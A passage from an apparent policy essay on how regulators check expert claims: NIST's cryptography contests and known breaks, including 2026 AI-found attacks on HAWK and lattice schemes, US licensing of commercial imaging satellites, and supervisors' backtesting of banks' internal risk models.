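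Outsiders broke several candidates during the competition. In February 2022, Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, published an attack on Rainbow, a signature scheme that was then a finalist. The attack recovered a secret key for the smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had kept SIKE in the competition for further study weeks earlier.

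NIST's staff could check these attacks without being able to invent them, by running the code and seeing whether it recovered a key, just as anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the primes. The attackers had good reason to report what they found, because breaking a well-known design makes a cryptographer's reputation. Outsiders could also repeat the attacks, so they did not have to trust NIST or the attackers.

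A design that survives a contest may still have a flaw that nobody has thought to look for. Specialists had studied the idea behind SIKE for 11 years, since its publication in 2011, before an attack broke it. The attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 for reasons unrelated to encryption. If NIST had chosen SIKE in the months before the attack, the contest would have produced an insecure standard.

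Contests are also slow. AES took nearly five years and the first post-quantum standards took eight. NIST publishes far more guidelines than it could hold contests for, and Preneel told the 2014 review that cryptographers were growing tired of checking them all. Dual_EC was one of four generators in a long technical document that few cryptographers had time to read.

### Laboratories with a checklist

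A strong cipher does not protect anyone if a manufacturer implements it badly. Since 1995 NIST has run a programme to validate hardware and software that use its ciphers. The manufacturer hires an accredited private laboratory, which checks the product against published requirements and reports the results. For example, the laboratory feeds known inputs to the product's version of AES and compares the outputs with the correct ones. This catches real mistakes without requiring the tester to know why AES is secure.

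A checklist can also preserve a mistake made by the people who wrote it. To have Dual_EC validated, a manufacturer had to include the NSA's original points, so the laboratories were enforcing the suspect part of the design. More than 50 validated products contained the generator, including a version of OpenSSL, free software that much of the internet relies on. In December 2013, OpenSSL's developers announced that a bug had prevented Dual_EC from working in that version. The version had still passed the laboratory's tests, and nobody had complained about the bug, presumably because nobody had used the generator.

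The ROCA flaw of 2017 did far more damage. It affected chips from the German company Infineon that made keys for RSA, a cipher whose security depends on nobody being able to factor the product of two secret primes. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software looked only for primes of the form

p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes and the chip chooses k and a. No number of this form is divisible by any of the primes in M, so the chip wastes less time on bad candidates. But it also has far fewer numbers to choose from. For the shortest keys, each prime was 256 bits long but had only about 99 bits of real choice in it.

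Researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered this without seeing Infineon's code. They generated large numbers of keys on smart cards, noticed a pattern in them, and adapted a factoring method by Don Coppersmith to exploit it. They estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $80 in rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key $40,000. An attacker could tell from a public key alone whether it was vulnerable. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

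Infineon's chips had been making these keys since at least 2012 and held certificates under both the American programme and Common Criteria, an international scheme. The evaluators could have examined the design, which the university researchers never saw. But the evaluators mainly checked for listed threats, such as someone extracting a key by measuring the chip's power use, and did not notice Infineon's home-made method of choosing primes. The researchers blamed the design's secrecy for the delay in finding the flaw, despite certification by experts.

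Even checking a list requires staff. A NIST official told CyberScoop that recent staff losses had hindered the programme's efforts to shorten its product queue, while manufacturers need approval for new post-quantum products.

### An AI joins the contest

In 2022 NIST asked for more post-quantum signature schemes, partly to avoid depending on one kind of mathematics. One entry, HAWK, reached the third round after two years of expert review. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

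According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one, which cut the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, for a small version that the designers had issued as a challenge. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's strength, but its main attraction was its compactness. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

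The Anthropic researcher who worked with Claude knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project. So neither the person running the attack nor the agency judging the contest needed contributory expertise in the field. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

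The same release contained a faster attack on a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds. The attack is still far too slow to run, so people have to check it on paper. Claude found it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), expects this kind of checking to be the bottleneck from now on. Computers can verify a formal proof, but Green points out that an expert often still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

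NIST soon had a harder result to judge. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published work by an internal Claude model on the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. Two weeks earlier it had sent the results to several outside cryptographers, who published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The main finding is a quantum attack that needs far fewer operations than experts had expected as the lattice's building blocks get larger. The standards keep those blocks at a fixed size and gain strength by using more of them. Against the current standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while older attacks, also impractical, need far fewer. But the group expects the new attack to improve.

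On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It gave no reasons, although in 2015 it had said it would generally release its analyses. Anyone who wanted to know why the standards were still safe had to read the outside cryptographers' assessment. NIST's conclusion agrees with theirs, so it is probably right, but the statement alone does not show whether NIST could have reached that conclusion without them.

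AI companies are in some ways better placed than the NSA to do this checking. They gain publicity from breaking a cipher and have no obvious use for a secret weakness. Several companies have capable models, so one can find what another misses or doesn't disclose. But they choose which ciphers to attack and whether to report failed attempts. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Claude searched, which is why the Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to report what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

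The government may also come to depend on companies that it has to judge. The Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to, runs the government's centre for testing frontier models. If its cryptographers rely on early warnings from a company's unreleased model, the department has something to lose by criticising that company. There is no public evidence so far that such dependence has softened any judgement. Publishing designs limits the danger, because a university or a rival company can then try to break a cipher without anyone's permission.

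That protection is now in doubt. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not name the ciphers. The privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement the next day does not seem to cover these discoveries. A few days later, according to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptographic work while the NSA considered requiring security clearances and a first look at any findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might also limit ordinary customers' use of AI to look for weaknesses.

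Keeping an attack secret for a while can be justified if criminals could use it before people have replaced the cipher. Letting the NSA see attacks first is harder to defend after Dual_EC, because the agency could use the weaknesses to eavesdrop before the people who need to fix them find out. NIST would again be relying on an agency with a conflict of interest, and the outside cryptographers who could help NIST question the NSA's advice might not be allowed to see the evidence.

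According to Soghoian, Schneier has heard from a reliable source that one of the broken ciphers uses P-256, an elliptic curve found across much of the internet. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. P-256 is one of 15 curves that NIST recommended after the NSA supplied the starting values for generating them. In 2014 Felten urged NIST to generate new curves in public, in case the NSA had chosen values that produced curves it secretly knew to be weak. NIST replied in 2015 that it knew of no attacks on the curves and would review them. A new attack might work equally well on any curve of that size, regardless of the starting values, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does until somebody publishes it.

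## Licensing commercial imaging satellites

In the United States, the civilian office that licenses commercial imaging satellites has depended on the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, much as NIST depended on the NSA for encryption. Companies use these satellites to photograph the ground and sell the pictures to farmers, newspapers, insurers and foreign governments. The same picture may help an aid agency find a bombed hospital and an army find its enemy's aircraft. For nearly three decades the government tried to judge how dangerous each system's pictures might be. Since 2020 it has mostly looked at whether customers can already buy similar pictures elsewhere.

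### What a sharper picture shows

Operators usually state resolution as ground sample distance, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Halving that distance puts four times as many pixels on the same object. In a 2-metre image, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about two pixels. An analyst can make out roads, buildings and large aircraft, but can't identify the car. At 50 centimetres the car covers about 32 pixels, enough to tell it from a lorry. At 25 centimetres it covers about 130, and the analyst can often tell a saloon from a pickup truck. A person seen from above still fills only two or three pixels, too few to recognise a face.

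Sharpness is only part of what makes an image useful. Someone following a convoy may prefer a blurry image every hour to a sharp one every week, and radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud.

### Who knew what

When Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992, no private imaging satellites existed. The Act's licensing clause, now in the U.S. Code's *General licensing authority*, authorises the Secretary of Commerce to license them "in consultation with other appropriate United States Government agencies". The Secretary gave this job to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which is better known for weather forecasts.

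The companies knew their own systems, which applicants have to describe to get a licence, including the satellite's sensor, orbit, finest resolution and ability to point sideways. The defence and intelligence agencies knew which sites were sensitive and what a picture of them might reveal. NOAA's small licensing office had little independent knowledge of the satellites or the security risks.

A 2017 memorandum between the agencies shows how much power this gave the Pentagon. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, reprints it in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). The Defense Department decided which conditions national security required, and the State Department did the same for foreign policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave advice. Defense and State each had to explain in writing which interest was at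 risk and why. If Commerce disagreed, the dispute could go through three committees to the Cabinet and then the President, but at every committee the draft licence had to include the conditions Defense or State wanted.

Defense could very likely have recognised a dangerous satellite and had strong reason to report one, but it might also have seen danger in harmless ones. People would blame Defense if it approved a satellite whose pictures later helped an enemy, whereas the company bore the cost of an unnecessary restriction. The company could not contest the restriction, because no agency could release another's information without permission.

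### From 50 centimetres to 25

Before June 2014, American companies could not sell images sharper than 50 centimetres on the open market. DigitalGlobe, the largest of them, had satellites that could do better, so it degraded its pictures before selling them to most customers. In 2013 it asked to sell images as sharp as 25 centimetres. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said in April 2014 that the intelligence agencies supported the request, and the Commerce Department approved it two months later. DigitalGlobe could immediately sell the best images its existing satellites took, but it could sell images as sharp as 25 centimetres only after its next satellite, WorldView-3, had been working for six months.

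The agencies did not publish the analysis behind their decision, so nobody outside the government could check the security judgement. Outsiders could not tell why a 40-centimetre image had been too dangerous to sell in May but not in July, or why the new limit was 25 centimetres and not 30. The government also had a commercial interest, because it was DigitalGlobe's biggest customer and needed the company to stay healthy. The decision may well have been right, since foreign companies were already selling 50-centimetre images and competing for the same buyers.

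### The limit on images of Israel

Congress had already written a test for Israel that outsiders could check. In 1995 President Clinton declassified more than 860,000 old spy-satellite photographs, which alarmed Israel. Senator Jon Kyl responded the next year with what became the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, according to *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* from Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network. The amendment permits a licence for images of Israel "only if such imagery is no more detailed or precise" than what commercial sources already sell. NOAA's resolution limit had stood at 2 metres since 1998, according to a briefing to the agency's advisory committee (Brothers, 2020).

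Anyone can apply this test by trying to buy an image of Tel Aviv from a foreign company. Yet NOAA kept the limit at 2 metres long after foreign companies began selling sharper images. Airbus had sold half-metre images from its Pléiades satellites since 2012. Michigan Public (2023) reports that by 2020 at least a dozen companies in eight countries were offering images far sharper than 2 metres.

Two archaeologists at Oxford, Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, needed sharper images to record damage to ancient sites across the region. A looter's pit 2 metres wide fills one pixel at the old limit but 25 at a resolution of 40 centimetres. In a 2018 paper they documented the foreign images on sale and argued that NOAA was no longer applying the amendment as Congress had written it. *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley 2020) describes the campaign that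 followed, which succeeded after Zerbini's death.

NOAA announced the change on 25 June 2020. The following month the Department of Commerce (2020) formally found that 40-centimetre images of Israel were "readily and consistently available" from foreign companies, and set the limit at that resolution. The archaeologists' influence is hard to judge, since American companies were losing sales and presumably wanted the change too. But Fradley and Zerbini could show that the limit was out of date without knowing how to build a satellite or what Israel's army wanted to hide. The amendment, however, set no timetable for checking the market, so an obsolete limit could survive for years.

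### The 2020 rule

In May 2020 Commerce adopted a similar test for American imaging satellites in general. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which explains the rule, says that the old approach had worked while American companies had few rivals. In 2006 the United States had 25 licences, and there were roughly 29 foreign systems. Over the next 14 years, foreign operators launched or planned more than 250 others. American radar companies could not take images sharper than 50 centimetres, while some foreign competitors were selling 24-centimetre images, so the limit cost American companies business and did little to keep the pictures from an enemy.

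Commerce had first proposed sorting satellites by risk, using a list of technical criteria. Commenters objected that nearly every commercial system would count as high-risk and that the list would soon be outdated. Several of them, along with NOAA's advisory committee, suggested sorting systems by whether similar data were already available, and Commerce agreed. It had an interest in doing so, because the rule aims in part to keep American companies ahead in the world market. The approach also matched its staff's expertise. NOAA calls the choice of tier "a quintessentially commercial question suited to the Secretary of Commerce".

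A system goes into Tier 1 and gets only minimal conditions if foreign companies or other sources outside Commerce's control already offer substantially the same data. If only American licensees offer such data, the system goes into Tier 2, and the government can order the company to stop photographing an area for a time. If nobody else offers such data, the system goes into Tier 3, where the government can also add temporary conditions of its own design.

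### One application through the tiers

Suppose a company wants to fly a radar satellite with a resolution of 15 centimetres, and the sharpest radar images on sale anywhere are at 24 centimetres. Commerce has seven days to decide whether the application is complete and another seven to choose a tier, consulting Defense and State. Commerce judges the satellite by what it could do, so the company gains nothing by promising to sell only 24-centimetre images. Commerce then considers whether a customer could use existing images instead, comparing their sharpness, how often the satellites pass overhead, the wavelengths they use and other features. Here it finds no substitute and puts the system in Tier 3.

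Defense and State now have 21 days to request temporary conditions. Defense might ask, for example, that the company sell no images sharper than 24 centimetres. Commerce must consider whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work and whether a milder one would be enough. But it has to accept Defense's findings on all three points as final unless it takes the dispute to the interagency committees.

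Commerce should decide on the licence within 60 days of declaring the application complete. It can refuse only if it has specific, credible evidence that the company will not obey the law or the licence. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the pictures would be dangerous.

The temporary condition can last for up to a year after the government first gets data good enough to show what the satellite can do. Commerce can extend it twice, by up to a year each time. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can personally request a further extension. When the condition ends, the company can sell its 15-centimetre images, and the satellite moves to Tier 2 because customers can then get such images, but only from an American licensee.

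A few years later, a foreign company starts selling similar images. Commerce moves the American satellite to Tier 1, and the government loses its power to order a pause. If the foreign company then goes bankrupt, the American satellite stays in Tier 1, because changes in the market can only loosen a licence's conditions.

The three-year clock has already affected commercial satellites. According to a company executive in Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*, NOAA lifted all its remaining resolution limits in August 2023, except over Israel. That was three years after the rule took effect.

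### What the availability test cannot judge

Companies can use the test to argue their case. An applicant can send Commerce evidence of what its competitors sell, and it can appeal its tier if Commerce has made a clear factual error. It cannot appeal a decision to the extent that the decision involves military or foreign affairs. Defense and State can still challenge a tier on security grounds, so secret judgements still play a part, but the departments now have to overturn a finding that outsiders can check.

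A tier measures whether restricting a satellite's pictures in the United States would make much difference, not how dangerous the pictures are. NOAA's reasoning is strong when a buyer could go to any of several foreign sellers, but weaker when there is only one, because that seller might be slow or expensive, or might be persuaded not to sell. In practice, the least restrictive foreign supplier can determine what American companies are allowed to sell, whatever its own reasons for selling.

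American officials sometimes act as if they can influence foreign suppliers. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, about the European company Airbus. The committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (2026) says that Airbus probably supplied pictures of American forces to MizarVision, a Chinese company, days before the United States went to war with Iran. Moolenaar wanted an assurance that this had stopped.

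When Commerce compares satellites to choose a tier, it considers only raw and lightly processed data, and ignores what customers can learn by analysing the images or combining them with other information. MizarVision illustrates the risk of leaving out such analysis. The Washington Times describes it as an AI company that has been tracking American military operations in the Middle East, and Moolenaar complained of annotated images giving the exact type, number and location of high-value military equipment. As software gets better at recognising aircraft, an ordinary satellite could become much more useful to an enemy while remaining in Tier 1.

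The test helps least with a new kind of satellite. Commerce has no market to consult, so it again has to rely on Defense and State, with less time than before. NOAA expects the government to use the period of temporary conditions to protect itself, for example by changing how it operates. That is sensible if the government can adapt in three years, but otherwise the Secretary of Defense or State has to keep asking for extensions.

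### Stopping the pictures in wartime

The order to pause is formally a limited-operations directive, commonly known as shutter control. The Secretary of Defense or State must make the decision personally and describe the interest at risk. The restriction should cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary, and officials must consider milder measures, such as delaying the pictures or making them less sharp. Commerce must impose the order at once even if it disagrees, and can then take its objection to the White House.

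The government has never publicly used this power. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead paid the company Space Imaging about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its pictures of the country. The company's satellite, Ikonos, took 1-metre images, the sharpest the public could then buy. The deal lasted about two months. It gave the military pictures it could use and avoided a court fight with news organisations over free speech, but it cut off public access as a legal order would have.

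The war in Ukraine showed how much governments had come to value commercial satellite images, which they used to find troops and assess bomb damage. In March 2025 the United States briefly cut off Ukraine's access to images from the American company Maxar. It did so through the government service that supplied them, so it did not need to change Maxar's licence.

In 2026 the government asked Planet Labs, a Californian company, to withhold images voluntarily. After the war with Iran began on 28 February, Planet held back its pictures of the region for 96 hours and then for 14 days, The American Bazaar (2026) reports. On 4 April Planet told customers it would withhold the images indefinitely. The hold applied to images taken since 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended, Shakil (2026) reports for Reuters. Planet would make exceptions case by case for urgent needs.

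Planet said that the government had asked every satellite imagery provider to do the same. Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* reports that other providers had imposed limits but had not heard from the government. Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, told Space.com that its controls did not follow a specific request (*'It probably will start a precedent'*). These accounts are hard to reconcile. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, later declined to answer questions about the requests.

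A formal order might not have been possible. Planet's sharper images have many foreign competitors, which would put them in Tier 1, although its daily coverage of nearly all the world's land may be unusual enough for Tier 2. But a request lacks the safeguards of an order, since no Cabinet member has to take responsibility for it or keep it as small and short as possible. A company may also find it hard to refuse when the government is its largest customer.

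It is doubtful that the restrictions protected anyone. Columbia Journalism Review reported that there was no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American satellite company. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the government's Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. His remark appears in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. If O'Connell is right, the war confirmed NOAA's reasoning in 2020 that holding back American pictures does little to stop an enemy from getting similar ones.

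The limits hurt journalists and aid workers more, since they may not be able to buy from a Chinese supplier. Early in the war, commercial images had helped reporters show that damage to American bases was worse than the Trump administration had admitted. The government may therefore have wanted the pictures withheld to protect its troops, to avoid embarrassment, or both, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered. The limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where researchers use satellite images to assess damage to civilian areas.

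### Licensing in late 2026

The 2020 rule and the separate test for Israel were both still in force in August 2026. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but by November Planet had only partly restored them.

Congress may give the security agencies more control again. Payload reports that the House Intelligence Committee has approved a bill that would block satellite operators from sharing with the public "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". According to Militarnyi, the committee has also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Someone would have to decide which images are sensitive, and could not do so by checking a foreign company's price list. If the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies decide without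 publishing their reasons, companies and journalists will again be unable to check the decision.

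## Checking banks' own models of derivatives risk

The Commerce Department can judge a satellite partly by looking at what foreign companies sell. Bank supervisors often have no comparable market to look at, because banks write many of their riskiest contracts for a single customer. Since 1996 supervisors have let large banks estimate these risks with their own models, and have checked the models mainly by comparing their forecasts with what happened next.

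A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose an airline pays a bank $4 million, and in return the bank agrees that if oil costs more than $80 a barrel in six months, it will pay the airline the difference on a million barrels. If oil is then at $95, the bank owes $15 million. Until then, the contract's value depends on the oil price, the time left and how sharply the price is likely to move, and somebody has to estimate the last of these. The bank's exposure also changes with the market. When oil is near $80, a one-dollar rise costs the bank roughly half a million dollars, but at $95 it costs closer to a million. A large bank holds thousands of such contracts, along with others meant to offset them.

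### Value at risk

Supervisors require banks to have enough capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. To decide how much capital a trading business needs, supervisors have to know how much it could lose. The usual measure is value at risk, or VaR, the loss a bank should exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is €10 million, it should lose more than that on about one day in a hundred.

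One way to calculate VaR is to apply the market's movements on each of the past 500 days to today's portfolio. The five worst results are 1 per cent of the total, so the fifth-worst loss is roughly the 99 per cent VaR. The bank must choose how far back to look, and a calm stretch of history produces a low figure. It must also revalue every contract for each day, which an outsider could not do without copying most of the bank's systems.

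The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes standards that its members turn into national rules. In 1993 it proposed fixed formulas for trading risk. Banks objected that the formulas gave too little credit for positions that offset each other, and that their own models did better. In a second proposal in 1995, the committee agreed to let banks use their own models. The committee's *Market risks overview* explains that these banks would still have to meet strict standards for managing risk.

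Supervisors also added a large safety margin. They wanted capital to cover ten days of losses, so banks typically multiply the one-day VaR by the square root of ten, which assumes that each day's movement is independent of the last. Banks then multiply the result by at least three. A steady one-day VaR of €10 million therefore requires about €95 million of capital.

### Counting the bad days

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sets out how supervisors check the figure. Every quarter, the bank counts the days in the past year, about 250 of them, on which it lost more than its VaR. Bankers call these days exceptions. A sound 99 per cent model should produce 2.5 a year on average, but the number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

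C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. The committee used this formula to draw three zones, and a bank with more exceptions has to multiply its VaR by a larger number.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance for a sound model | Chance for a model exceeded on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
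| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

In the red zone, the higher multiplier is meant to apply automatically. In the yellow zone, a higher multiplier also applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound, so the bank, which knows more than the regulator, has to produce the evidence.

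The supervisor still has to judge that evidence. The committee listed possible causes of exceptions, such as an overseas office reporting its positions wrongly, a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225, or markets moving in a way that no model based on the past would have predicted. Telling these apart takes interactional expertise, because the bank's modellers have a reason to blame the market.

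The test is also weak. A sound model falls outside the green zone about 11 per cent of the time, while a model whose loss estimates are exceeded twice as often as they should be stays inside it about 44 per cent of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. With the limit at seven exceptions, the sound model would fail 1.4 per cent of the time, but the flawed model would pass 76 per cent of the time.

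If trading results follow a bell curve, a model whose VaR is exceeded on 2 per cent of days understates VaR by about 12 per cent. Weighted by probability, the multipliers in the table average about 3.3 for this model and 3.05 for a sound one. If the supervisor always imposes the penalties, they recover most of what the bank saves by understating its risk, but only after the bank has had the saving.

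A backtest can miss rare, very large losses. A bank that sells protection against a company's collapse might earn €20,000 a day, except on one day in 2,500, when it loses €200 million. On average it would lose €60,000 a day. Its 99 per cent VaR would show no loss, because the large loss happens on far fewer than 1 per cent of days. A year's backtest has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such loss, and if one does occur, it counts as a single exception and the bank stays in the green zone. The committee told supervisors to worry more about exceptions that greatly exceed VaR, but a loss of €11 million adds as much to the count as one of €200 million.

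### Banks that are short of capital

A bank that understates its VaR needs less capital now but may need more later, if its losses exceed the reported VaR on enough days. Understating is most attractive to a bank that would struggle to raise money now. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for evidence of this behavior in the trading portfolios of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. These portfolios held derivatives alongside shares, bonds and other assets.

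A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in a hundred. If a bank has more of these exceptions when its capital is low, the likely reason is that its reported VaR is too low, not that it is taking more risk. To test for this, the researchers compared each bank with its own average and allowed for market-wide shocks in each quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter.

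The banks' models were too cautious before 2007 and failed in the crisis. Sound models would have produced 0.63 exceptions per quarter, but the banks averaged 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 between 2007 and 2009. The average over the whole period was 0.54, so a supervisor who saw only that figure might have thought the models a little cautious.

The crisis also makes the result harder to interpret. A bank hit by falling prices might have both little capital and an outdated model, even if nobody deliberately understated its risk. To distinguish deliberate understatement from an outdated model, Begley and colleagues looked at banks near the edge of the green zone. A bank that expects to leave the zone anyway has less reason to avoid another exception. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

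The first group had only 24 observations, compared with 392 in the second, and banks with many recent exceptions may simply have had worse models. The larger effect of low capital in the first group is more telling, because one would expect it if banks were responding to incentives. Even that result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in the full sample, although it gets stronger when the researchers compare only banks close to the boundary.

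Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that a bank with one standard deviation less equity understated its VaR by about 20 per cent. Banks choose the historical data, volatilities and correlations that go into the calculation, so they have plenty of room to do this, as JPMorgan's change of model in 2012 showed.

### The same portfolio in 17 banks

Supervisors can also give several banks the same portfolio and compare the risk estimates from their models. In January 2013 the Basel Committee (2013) reported on an exercise in which 15 banks assessed invented portfolios, mostly of simple products. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reported that December on a second exercise, with 17 banks in nine countries and more complicated derivatives. Teams of supervisors visited six of the banks to find out why their estimates differed.

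For the largest mixed portfolio, the banks' models implied capital requirements ranging from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. National supervisors had set different multipliers, but most of the variation came from the models, since applying a multiplier of three to every bank left the range unchanged.

One source of disagreement was how far losses in one part of the portfolio would coincide with losses in another. When the banks combined the positions, they reported a VaR between 60 and 87 per cent lower than the sum of the separate VaRs. If that sum had been €100 million, one bank would have reported €40 million and another €13 million. The committee recalculated the figures using the same length of history and method of scaling and picking out the worst days for every bank. That removed only about a third of the variation. The rest came from the gains and losses each bank calculated for the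 portfolio on past days.

Regulators can run an exercise like this with little of the knowledge needed to build the models, and it can expose a bank whose figures are far below everyone else's. It cannot show which bank is right, because the outlier might have the best model and all 17 might have missed the same danger. The committee did not try to judge which was right. The portfolios were also invented, so the results do not show how much the banks' real requirements differed.

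### What the loan studies add

The best evidence that banks bias their models comes from loans rather than derivatives. In 2007 a new agreement, Basel II, let banks use their own models to set capital for lending too. The key figure is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Banks that lend to the same firm all estimate the same probability, so researchers can compare their estimates directly.

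Backtesting is slow when defaults are rare. If a bank estimates the annual probability of default at 0.38 per cent for each of 1,000 firms, and the true figure is 0.5 per cent, there will be an average of five defaults a year instead of the predicted four or so. A supervisor could wait many years before being sure that the difference was not luck. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so each extra year of data adds less evidence than it would if defaults were independent.

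In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 45 German banks that moved their loans to the new system in stages. Because supervisors had to approve each model first, a firm could have one loan whose capital requirement depended on the lender's estimate and another, from a different bank, whose requirement did not. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

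The loans in the new system also defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The same banks did not similarly underestimate defaults on loans still outside the system. Interest rates on the modelled loans were higher on average, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were risky and charged for the risk.

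Before approving these models, supervisors required banks to show that they had used each one for at least three years, and they delayed approval of those they did not trust. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them. Behn and colleagues did not accuse the banks of fraud, and found no sudden drop in a borrower's estimated probability of default when an existing loan changed systems. The gap was largest for loans made after the reform. A model that looks reliable on past loans can become less reliable once a bank has a reason to favour borrowers whose risk the model understates.

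American data support the same conclusion. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied risk estimates that 15 banks made between 2010 and 2013 for loans shared among several banks, comparing each estimate with the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median and another's averaged 69 per cent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default. Across whole loan portfolios, their estimates differed from those of banks with more capital by as much as a full percentage point.

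The link between capital and forecasts remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect cautious banks holding more capital and making gloomier forecasts. The link was weaker for loans to publicly traded companies, where outsiders have more information and a bank has less freedom to choose its estimate. Banks with little capital also set interest rates that matched their reported probabilities of default less closely, which suggests they knew things about their borrowers that the estimates left out.

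Both studies have one important advantage over the trading study, which is that they compare estimates of the same borrower at the same time. If a supervisor can miss a bias this large in ordinary loans, a bias in derivatives is unlikely to be easier to detect, though the studies do not prove that banks understate derivatives risk to the same extent.

### Why supervisors kept the models

The simple alternative also has faults. Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, banks needed as much capital for a loan to a solid manufacturer as for a loan to a struggling one. The riskier borrower paid more interest, so banks had an incentive to lend to it. A crude formula for derivatives can also require a bank to hold capital against two positions whose risks cancel out, which discourages it from reducing its risk.

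The Basel Committee also thinks some variation between banks' models is healthy. If every bank used the same model, they might all sell the same assets when it showed high risk, driving prices down further. Banks need good models to manage themselves anyway, and a supervisor who relies only on a fixed formula may learn little about how they do so.

These are good reasons to have internal models and examine them, but weaker reasons to let a bank's estimate determine its own capital requirement, because doing so gives the bank a motive to make the estimate too low. The later reforms mostly keep the models but limit how much a bank can gain from them.

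### Closer tests and a floor

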